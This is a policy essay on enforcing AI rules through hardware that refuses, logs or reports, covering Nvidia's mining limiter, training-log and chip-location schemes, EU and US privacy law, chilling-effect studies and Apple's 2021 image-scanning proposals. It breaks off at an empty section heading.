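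Nvidia has already sold consumer graphics cards that refuse part of a lawful computation. In early 2021, people were buying so many gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid participants for doing enormous numbers of calculations, that gamers could not get them. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021). Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for professional miners at the same time, so the limit also helped it sell different products to different customers.

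Ethereum mining was an easier target than AI because the detector had to recognise only one public algorithm, which every miner had to run in the same form. It didn't have to judge why someone was mining. Nor did it have to stop mining completely, because Nvidia only wanted to make the cards less attractive to people who bought them for profit.

Within weeks, in mid-March, Nvidia released a developer driver containing code meant for internal use, which removed the Ethereum mining limit on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver restored the limit and that cards shipped from mid-May required the new version. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised that their boxes would be labeled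 "Lite Hash Rate" and that the change would not affect cards people had already bought.

Within weeks, outside programmers had mining software running at 70% to 80% of full speed on several cards, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. A complete bypass took about a year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The weakened limit still cost miners money for months, which could be enough for Nvidia. It would not be enough for a legislature that wanted to stop people from making weapons, because a single success could do the damage and one person's bypass can spread to everyone as a download.

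Nvidia itself removed the limit with a driver update, without any change to the hardware. In October 2022, weeks after Ethereum had abandoned mining, the owner of an RTX 3080 Ti measured the card's mining speed and found that a new driver had doubled it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the driver's release notes did not mention the change.

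### Gaming cards and AI since the limiter

Nvidia has also held back AI on consumer cards, with less publicity. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the policy research institute IAPS, reports that the company has artificially limited the AI performance of some of these cards in recent years, and that the licence terms for its consumer drivers prohibit use in data centres. IAPS explains that chip makers want businesses to buy data-centre cards, which can cost more than ten times as much. It judged that a large enough stock of gaming cards could train a model like GPT-4 despite these limits.

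American export controls gave Nvidia another reason to restrict gaming cards. Before Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D, a version of the RTX 5090 for China, a user on a Chinese forum claimed that the card locked itself after three seconds of certain workloads. Tom's Hardware reported the claim, which also covered cryptocurrency mining and the use of several cards together, in *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. This single pre-launch report is too little evidence to establish that the cards sold to buyers recognise AI work and refuse it.

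The limits on its successor are better documented and much simpler. Nvidia gave the RTX 5090 D v2 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and narrowed the connection to that memory. Jon Peddie Research's *second best not good enough says china* reports that Chinese customs refused to let the card in from May 2026, and describes it as unsuitable for serious AI work. That depends on what counts as serious, since the 17-gigabyte model that Willison ran on a laptop would fit easily in 24 gigabytes. Reducing memory blocks larger models and allows smaller ones, whatever the owner wants to do with them.

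These limits all concern speed, scale or a suspected type of workload, and none distinguishes a lawful request to an AI model from an unlawful one.

### Refusal as a form of power

A refusing device keeps no record that the police could seize and use against its owner, but it can still give a government a great deal of control. A person can break an ordinary ban and go to court, where prosecutors must prove their case and the defendant can argue that the law doesn't apply or is itself unlawful. A device that refuses prevents the act, so there is nothing to prosecute. The refusal takes effect before any judge has reviewed it, and usually no judge ever does.

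*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the largest training runs technically infeasible as well as illegal. It compares a block in the chip to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker receives any wages. The comparison is good, but it leaves out refunds. A worker whose employer has withheld too much can file a return and get the money back, and a refusing device needs an equivalent for people it wrongly blocks.

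In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain contrasted the personal computer, on which owners could run code from anyone, with the "tethered appliance", which the maker, but not the owner, can keep changing after the sale. Tethering makes possible what Zittrain called perfect enforcement, which takes three forms. The maker can design a device so that a forbidden act never works. A court can order the maker to alter devices that people already own. The authorities can use the device to watch its owner. The first two are refusals, and the third includes logging and reporting.

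Zittrain's main example of a court order is a patent case about video recorders. In 2006, a federal judge in Texas found that EchoStar's recorders infringed a TiVo patent and ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in most of them, including those in customers' homes. EchoStar could do this remotely, without entering anyone's home. The customers had broken no law and weren't parties to the case, but they would have lost a function they had paid for if an appeals court hadn't suspended the order before it took effect.

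One of Zittrain's objections to perfect enforcement is that legislatures write laws on the assumption that enforcement will be incomplete. Incomplete enforcement gives people room to ignore a foolish rule and gives the public time to notice that it is foolish. Perfect enforcement applies any mistake in the rule to everyone at once. A manufacturer that can block one category of request for a democracy can also block another for a government that does not respect the rule of law.

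Zittrain treated personal computers as the main alternative to tethered appliances, but an AI content rule that locks the chip, operating system and programs together would turn the computer into one of those appliances. Updates can also easily change a rule. Nvidia removed its limiter by accident, restored it and then dropped it without an announcement. Updates can make a device stricter too. In 2022, Apple used one to shorten the time for which iPhones in China could receive files from strangers.

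One serious argument for devices that refuse is that punishment is harsh and unevenly applied. Police choose whom to stop, prosecutors choose whom to charge, and people with money can hire better lawyers. A device that refuses applies the same test to every owner. A teenager who makes a stupid request gets an error message instead of a criminal record, and the police have no reason to search the teenager's bedroom. Many people would reasonably prefer this to a ban that police enforce by seizing computers.

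The reply is strongest for a narrow rule with few legitimate exceptions, such as a ban on sexual images of children. It is weaker where the same request can be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. A security researcher and a thief may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of software, and a device that treats them identically will be wrong about one of them. Equal treatment also does not protect users from a bad rule. If the rule-setter bans requests about organising a strike, the device will block those requests from everyone.

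### Wrongful refusals and appeal

Even a good rule will lead to some wrong refusals, as providers' filters already do. A user refused by one provider can often try another, but if the law requires a block in every device, a wrongly refused user has no alternative.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, and the operator chooses how high it must be before the system raises a flag. That choice affects who is harmed by the classifier's errors. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a company with paying customers would. If the law punishes manufacturers only for failing to block prohibited computations, they will also accept more false alarms, and their devices will block more of their customers' lawful work.

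People have to know that the device has refused before they can appeal. An error message makes that plain. A slow-down of the kind that Ma and Forzani designed might not, because a computer can be slow for many reasons. The graphics-card owner who discovered the end of Nvidia's mining limit did so by running a speed test, which most people would not think to do. A fair rule would therefore have to require a visible notice that names the restriction, and require the maker to announce changes. Nvidia did announce a change in 2021, by labelling its boxes, but apparently failed to do so in 2022.

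An owner who appeals a refusal needs evidence, but a refusing device keeps no record, so the request and the detector's verdict may both be gone by the time the owner complains. The owner can save a copy of the request and show it to a reviewer, but that means disclosing its content. This may be only a nuisance for a novelist whose device has blocked a murder scene, but the appeal could be more dangerous than the refusal for a lawyer with a client's confession or a patient asking about an illegal drug. The people with the best reasons for secrecy are the least likely to complain, so a regulator who counts appeals will underestimate the errors that affect them.

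After a successful appeal, the manufacturer could correct the detector for everyone, but this requires the ability to update devices remotely, which worried Zittrain. Alternatively, the authority could issue a signed exemption to one person, much like one of Petrie's licences. A hospital could seek an exemption for its laboratory without much embarrassment, but a private owner would have to tell the authority who they are and what they want to do with AI, information that a refusing device does not otherwise collect.

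## What a device log records and who can come to read it

An owner who wants to challenge a wrongful refusal needs a record of what happened, which a logging device would have. But a detective, a divorce lawyer or a thief could use the same record. How much they learn depends first on what the device records.

### From a counter to a full transcript

The least revealing log is a single count of the operations a chip has performed. Someone who read it would learn little beyond how heavily the computer had been used. Graphics chips already count their operations to help programmers find out why software is slow, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset these counters. To enforce a cap on total computation, a counter would have to only go up and to keep its value when the power is off. Permanent memory is slow and wears out with constant rewriting, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest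 saving the count about once an hour, with a small reserve of electricity for a last save if the power fails.

A count becomes more revealing once the device adds times. The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari took every second would amount to nearly 780,000 numbers a day. They include nothing the owner typed, but a log like this could help enforce a ban on training models at home, since five seconds of readings are usually enough to recognise training. It would also show when somebody was using the machine.

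To enforce a ban on particular models, the device could log the fingerprint, or hash, of each model file it loads. Nobody can turn a hash back into the file, but a reader of the log could download the popular open-weight models, compute their hashes and look for matches. This would identify every well-known model the device had loaded. Some of those could reveal a lot about the owner, such as a model tuned for erotic stories or for advising people with HIV. A model that the owner fine-tuned privately would match nothing on the reader's list, but if its hash turned up on a second computer, the reader would know that the two owners had shared a file.

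Saved copies of the weights could help enforce a ban on training certain kinds of model, because weights carry traces of the training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, fine-tuned a small model 36 times on 18 datasets from five subject areas, including medicine and computer code. A classifier given only the models' answers to bland requests, such as one to describe a morning routine, identified the subject area of datasets not used in its training 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given only statistics on the weights, it was right 42% of the time, which could be luck with so few datasets. When its training included another model fine-tuned on the same dataset, it identified the dataset from the answers in 34 of 36 cases. An investigator is therefore much more likely to identify the training data if they already suspect a particular collection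 of documents.

A reader who also has the original model can learn more. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal values of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces were much weaker when the training data were more varied. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested whether a given text had been in the training data and scored 0.775, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So if someone fine-tunes a model on ten years of diaries, the resulting file reveals something about the diaries, and so would a log containing the model's weights.

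To enforce a rule about content, such as a ban on sexual images of children, the log must contain the prompts and outputs themselves. The device could save only those that its detector flags, but some would be flagged by mistake, and the owner would have to explain them. Saving everything would be easy for text, since a person who exchanges 10,000 words a day with a model produces only about 22 megabytes a year. But anyone who read the full log would see the owner's medical symptoms, quarrels and unsent letters, along with anything illegal.

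A transcript may also become strong evidence. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to predict a model's exact output on four types of Nvidia data-centre chip. An inspector could rerun a logged prompt and check whether the output matches the log exactly. If this worked on home machines, it could establish that a particular model wrote a text, but not who was using the machine.

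### Shavit's weight snapshots

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a log of AI training that would let a government check whether a company had trained a forbidden model. The company would not have to reveal its models or data.

At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy and stores the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, which includes the data in order, the settings and versions of the weights saved along the way.

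Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce the transcript of a training run that would have produced the hashed weights. The two sides test the transcript on a small, isolated group of computers that both trust. They repeat a stretch of the training from one saved version of the weights and check that the result is close to the next saved version. It won't match exactly, because hardware noise makes even identical runs drift apart. Software on the same computers then checks the transcript against the rules, such as those on total computation or forbidden data. The inspectors see the result of this check but not the transcript's contents.

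A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one that holds an incriminating snapshot. If a fraction q of the owner's chips hold one, a random sample of s chips misses them all with probability (1 − q)^s. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 chips, each taking a snapshot about every ten days, and the training run would take a single Nvidia H100 about 115,000 days. To finish within 30 days, the run would need about 3,800 chips. About 95% of them would take at least one snapshot in that time, so q is about 3.6%. Just over 60 inspections a month would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. Catching a much smaller run, the size of GPT-3, would require more than 24,000 inspections a year for the same owner.

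Snapshot logging is impractical for home computers. A person who fine-tunes a model for one day on one gaming card would have less than a 10% chance of leaving a snapshot, and inspectors would have to pick that card out of millions. More frequent snapshots would raise that chance, but the owner would have to store them, and each copy of even a laptop-sized model can take up tens of gigabytes. The owner would also need a transcript for every hobby project, because a snapshot alone doesn't show whether it came from a small run or a large one.

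Shavit intended the scheme for specialised data-centre chips, not for home use, and left out gaming cards. Shavit wrote that policing people's use of their own computers through hardware would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Later work has mostly kept to data centres too. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways for states to check on each other, one of which uses chips that log traces of their activity. They cover only uses of thousands of chips, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Ansari considers the counters already in the H100 the cheapest starting point but the weakest, because they were designed for debugging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that remain informative when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer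 around it.

The nearest thing to a working training log was built out of concern about unreliable research. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that adds a signed entry to a record each time training changes the weights. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after, and the system repeats some steps at random to check them. Training a model with about two billion parameters took at most 19% longer with this system. Researchers who want others to believe their results have a good reason to leave it running, but a home user who is legally required to keep a log may want it to fail.

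*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes everything entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector receives the hashes immediately, so this is partly a reporting design. However, the hashes reveal almost nothing until the inspector challenges the owner to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. A similar system at home would keep private data from the inspector most of the time, but the owner would have to save every prompt in case of a challenge.

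### Logs sealed against their owners

A log is reliable evidence against its owner only if the owner cannot rewrite it without being detected. Engineers usually chain the entries: each one includes a hash of the one before, so changing Tuesday's entry breaks its link to Wednesday's. To prevent the owner from recomputing the chain from Tuesday onwards, the device signs each entry with a key that the owner cannot extract. A counter that never goes down helps reveal when someone has removed the latest entries.

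The result is tamper-evident, which O'Gara and colleagues distinguish from tamper-proof. Tamper-proof hardware withstands every relevant attacker, whereas tamper-evident hardware may fail to stop an attack but lets an inspector quickly see that one took place. Ansari argues that AI rules should aim for tamper evidence, much as nuclear inspectors do.

Tamper evidence works better for a treaty than for a household. It is useful only if somebody checks for it, and a damaged log does not show what the owner was doing. The law would therefore have to make the damage itself an offence. Shavit compares the problem to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is already an indication of guilt. Treating a damaged log the same way is fair to a company with lawyers and a compliance department, but much less fair to a family whose laptop drive has failed.

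Microsoft's Recall, announced in May 2024, is a log that the owner controls. It saves frequent screenshots on certain Windows computers so that people can search for something they saw earlier. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that other programs on the machine could read the early version's database. Microsoft postponed the launch, encrypted the database and made the feature optional. Owners can pause Recall, exclude programs and delete what it has saved. Recall is therefore almost useless for enforcing a rule, since an owner who broke the rule would delete the evidence first.

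A sealed log, like a lorry's tachograph, stops the owner from deleting entries but can still let the owner read them. An owner who can see the entries can spot a mistake and prepare a defence. Newer North Korean phones prevent this by hiding their screenshots from the owner. Encryption can keep other people from reading a log for a time, but it doesn't determine who will have access in ten years. Chinese police have already extracted senders' details from iPhone AirDrop logs that Apple did not create for them.

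### European law on keeping the record

For European courts, keeping a record raises a legal question even if nobody has opened it. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The police could then ask for it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid. The court held that the duty to store the data was "in itself an interference" with the right to private life, and that access by the authorities was "a further interference".

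An interference can be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate. The directive failed because it covered practically everyone and had too few safeguards. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) notes that the court called blanket storage particularly serious but did not find that it violated the essence of the right to privacy. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (2025) explains that a law that infringes the essence of a right is illegal whatever its benefits. The court did not find such an infringement partly because the directive left out the content of messages. A law that made computers keep every prompt could not be defended on that ground, while a law requiring a count of operations would be much easier to justify.

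Many member states withdrew their own storage laws after the judgment, but Sweden and the United Kingdom kept theirs. The CJEU then applied the same principles to national laws in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016). Later judgments made exceptions. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), the court let Spanish police investigating a stolen phone seek the names of people whose SIM cards had been used in it. The crime did not have to be serious, because the data revealed so little. *The Court of Justice and the ban on bulk data retention* describes this judgment as a retouching of the earlier case law. In 2020, the court allowed general storage for a limited time when a state faces a real threat to national security.

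The CJEU retreated furthest in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), a case about a French authority that pursues people who share copyrighted files. It held that storing everybody's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, is not necessarily a serious interference. According to OPI's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21*, this holds only if the law ensures a "genuinely watertight separation" between different kinds of stored data. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls the ruling a partial departure from the court's strict approach. *CJEU saved the HADOPI*, by the digital rights group EDRi, points out that the court had called the same practice a serious interference in 2020, and accuses the court of rewarding governments that had ignored its rulings for a decade.

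These cases weakened the limits on storage, but the court still counts storage as an interference. They concerned records held by companies, so a compulsory log inside a person's own computer would be a new kind of case. A duty to store private information is arguably no less of an interference when the storage is in the person's home. In October 2024, the CJEU ruled in an Austrian case that police generally need approval from a court or an independent body before they search a phone's data. The case concerned a phone seized over a parcel of cannabis, and the ruling lets police search for evidence of minor crimes too, if the search is proportionate.

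### American law on opening it

American courts have been more permissive about storage. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of their customers' transactions, reasoning that record-keeping without disclosure to the government was not a search. Under the "third-party doctrine", people also have weaker protection for information they have given to a company. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) argues that, because of this doctrine, American judges would probably not have found an interference with privacy even in police access to the phone records at issue in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history.

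A log on the owner's machine has better legal protection. In 2009, police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found guns in the car and searched his phone, where they found material linking him to a gang. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously decided that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The court reasoned that phones hold far more information about a person than anything else found in a pocket.

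Even under *Riley*, police can search a device without a warrant if the owner consents or in an emergency. Border officers searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the 2024 fiscal year, nearly always without a warrant. A spouse or former employer can ask for relevant files in a civil lawsuit. When police do get a warrant, it can cover whatever records exist, so a law that requires more logging increases what they can find.

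The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves, offers some help to an owner who has locked the log. It doesn't usually protect the contents of files that already exist. But handing files over can itself be testimony, because it confirms that they exist and that the person controls them. State supreme courts have disagreed about whether a suspect can be forced to reveal a passcode. Pennsylvania's refused to require it in 2019, while New Jersey's allowed it in 2020, reasoning that the state already knew the phones and passcodes were the suspect's.

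If the authorities held a key to the log, this protection would be irrelevant. The police would still need a warrant under *Riley*, but they would not need the owner to say or unlock anything. Who holds the key may therefore affect an American owner's rights more than any other design choice.

### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers in the republican tradition think that a laptop's owner loses something when the laptop keeps a sealed log, even if nobody opens it for ten years. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when somebody else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. The standard example is a slave who may live comfortably for years, but only because a kind master allows it. In 2013 the historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to surveillance, arguing that people lose liberty when someone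 has the power to read their emails, whether or not anyone does. Similarly, the owner of a laptop with a sealed log depends on the restraint of whoever can open it.

In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), Kevin Macnish argues that data do not violate privacy if nobody reads them. If you leave your diary in a café and a stranger keeps it safe without opening it, you have lost control of it and may be anxious, but nobody has learned your secrets. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a suit over the army's files on civilian political activity. It held, by five votes to four, that feeling inhibited by the files' existence was not enough of an injury to bring a case.

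Macnish is right that losing privacy differs from risking its loss, but the diary example works partly because the stranger gives the diary back. A compulsory log remains available to the state, and the people who can read it may change. A woman in Texas who asked an AI model about abortion pills in early 2021 was asking about something legal there, but the state has since banned nearly all abortions. Texas can't punish her for what was lawful at the time, but the old log entry could still make her a suspect after a later miscarriage.

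The republican argument could also imply that everyone is dominated at home, since police are already able to break down any door in the country, and few people accept that conclusion. Pettit answers that power dominates when it is arbitrary, so laws and courts that force officials to justify themselves can make it acceptable. The powers of whoever reads the log therefore matter more than whether the log exists. If only a judge can authorise access, and the owner must be told, the log is much less threatening than one that any officer can open in the street.

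### Whether people behave differently

Data that nobody reads may still harm people if learning that somebody could be collecting it changes what they do. Researchers could test this after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency could collect. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, all legal to read, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell abruptly after the revelations, by nearly 30% according to Reuters, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable change.

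The design can't rule out other causes. Interest in terrorism follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised it just before Snowden's disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney removed the article on Hamas from part of the analysis because fighting in Gaza had distorted its figures.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect with different data in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014. They asked people how likely each of 282 Google search terms was to get someone into trouble, and tracked searches for those terms in 11 countries. In the United States, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly two points on Google's 100-point index. Sören Preibusch, in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), found that interest in privacy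 rose only briefly and that most people's habits hardly changed. Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment with 255 people, *Under Surveillance* (2016), suggests that such averages may hide differences between people. Reminders of surveillance made some participants less willing to voice an unpopular opinion online, depending on whether they thought the surveillance was justified.

A German survey is closer to the case of a log that nobody is likely to read. In 2008, shortly after Germany began requiring companies to store phone and internet records, the polling firm Forsa surveyed about 1,000 people on how they would react. About half said they would avoid contacting a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug advice service by phone or email if they needed one. Only 11% said they had already avoided phone or email on some occasion because of the law. Opponents of the law commissioned the survey.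 What people say they would do is also weak evidence of what they do, as the gap between the two figures suggests.

Together, these studies suggest that records affect people's behavior even when nobody reads them, although the effect may be small for most people and large for a few. A compulsory log of prompts would probably deter more people than phone records did, because it would contain their words. A government could avoid deterring anyone by keeping the log secret, but device owners could not then object to this power because they would not know it existed.

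## How a device reports, and how often it would be wrong

A reporting device sends its information out immediately, whereas a log can sit on a laptop for years before anyone opens it. The owner's privacy therefore depends on what triggers a report and who receives it.

Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to include eCall, a reporting device that phones the emergency services after a serious crash and transmits the time and the car's location, direction of travel and identification number. Its report, like any other, has five parts. The trigger is a reading from the crash sensors, the content is the message, and the threshold is how violent the crash has to be. The recipient is an emergency call centre, and the consequence is that an ambulance sets out. A government could use nearly the same equipment to fine drivers by changing the trigger to speeding and the recipient to the traffic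 police.

A device can also report on a schedule, whatever its owner has been doing. These routine reports contain the same kind of information about everyone, such as a chip's location, and don't imply wrongdoing. The device sends a suspicion report only when a detector has flagged an act, so the report singles out someone who may be innocent. A missing routine report can also make an owner look suspicious.

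### The Chip Security Act

Of the routine reports a device can make, American legislators have argued most about a chip's location. Smugglers evade US export controls by buying the best AI chips through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia and shipping them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Huang told senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

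The Chip Security Act is a bill to track chips after they leave the United States. It doesn't prescribe a method, but the one Transformer describes works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its built-in key, as in attestation, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out China, since Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away. It would not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Sumatra.

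A congested network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer as long as its key stays secret. A data centre with a poor connection might therefore fail the test even if its operator had given its true location. That mistake would be fairly harmless, but someone would have to check the building, which is expensive.

The bill has become less strict about how companies comply. The version that U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. Export licence holders also had to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s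 Chip Security Act*. Exporters would still have to adopt security measures under that version, but these might be on-site audits or legal attestations instead of trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would have to give the department information on request. If the department accepted audits, a company could comply without its chips reporting anything.

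If a company does use trackers, the chip answers a server, the company learns roughly where the chip is, and the company tells the government if something is wrong. This makes the chip a reporting device, even though no official ever contacts it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, maintains that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is fair for the timing method, since a rough location reveals nothing about what the chip computes, but it would be less reassuring if the same channel later carried more information. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an early draft put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, until after a feasibility study, so the drafters had already considered them.

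Opponents have focused on security and trade. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location checks would create new weaknesses in the systems the chips run. CSIS adds that the draft did not specify what should happen if users fake the signals, and that foreign customers may lose trust in American chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it, though they never put this in writing.

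The cost estimates support Foster. Transformer reports that IAPS expected to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year worldwide. The firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. Nvidia is already moving in this direction. According to Faisal, it announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

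By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July its backers got it and two other chip bills into a planned amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and describes the chip bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)).

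### China and the H20

The bill affected Nvidia's business in China more than a year before it neared a final vote. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It told Nvidia to explain the backdoor risks and hand over supporting documents.

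Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of a tracker in the H20, and Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* notes that the regulator pointed to the proposed Act. Still, the suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those devices were in the packaging and the servers, not in the chips, but that distinction might not reassure Chinese customers.

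Nvidia could not easily prove that its chips don't secretly report on buyers, because a buyer can watch what a chip sends over a network for months and still not know what a future firmware update will make it send. Owners of home computers would face the same uncertainty, and few have a regulator to ask questions for them.

### Apple's two features

In August 2021, Apple proposed the best-known suspicion report for personal devices, which looked for sexual images and could end with a report to the authorities. On the same day, it announced a feature that also looked for sexual images but kept its findings on the phone.

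The milder feature, Communication Safety, applied to children's accounts in Apple's Messages app. A model on the phone examined each picture the child received or was about to send. If the picture seemed to contain nudity, the phone blurred it, showed a warning and offered help, but the child could still choose to view it. Apple originally planned to let parents of children under 13 have the phone alert them when the child went ahead. Critics objected that this could expose a gay or abused child to a hostile parent, and Apple removed the alert before releasing the feature that December.

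The other feature would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, for known images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, keeps hashes of images it has already identified. Apple planned to put an encrypted list of hashes on every iPhone, using only those supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries.

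For each photo, the phone would compute a hash with a program called NeuralHash. Unlike the hash of a model file, this "perceptual" hash stays the same when someone resizes a picture or changes its colours a little. The phone would compare the hash with the list in encrypted form, so that neither the phone nor its owner could read the result. The phone would then upload the photo with an encrypted "voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the picture.

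Apple could not open the vouchers one at a time. Each matching voucher carried a share of a secret key, and Apple needed about 30 shares to work out the key. Just as it takes two points to fix a straight line, it takes 30 to fix a certain kind of curve. The key is where that curve crosses the axis, which 29 points do not reveal. Once an account had enough matching vouchers, an Apple employee would look at the small copies of the matching pictures. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report the owner to NCMEC, which works with the police.

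Apple claimed that it would wrongly flag a given account less than once in a trillion years of use. Its *Security Threat Model Review* (2021) explains the threshold of 30 matches for flagging an account. In tests on 100 million innocent photos, NeuralHash made three false matches, or about one in 33 million, but Apple assumed one in a million to be safe. At that rate, 100,000 photos would produce an average of 0.1 false matches, and reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible.

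The calculation assumes that errors are independent. But people take many pictures of the same scene, so if one resembles something on the list, the next ten may too. Errors can also be deliberate. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had found NeuralHash in existing iPhone software and produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. A malicious person could in principle send such pictures to somebody else. Apple answered that the final version would differ, that a second, secret hash on its servers would check the matches, and that a person would review them before anyone reported anything. These are good answers to the risk of false accusation, but they also mean that the trillion-to-one figure depended heavily on safeguards outside the phone.

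### "Bugs in Our Pockets"

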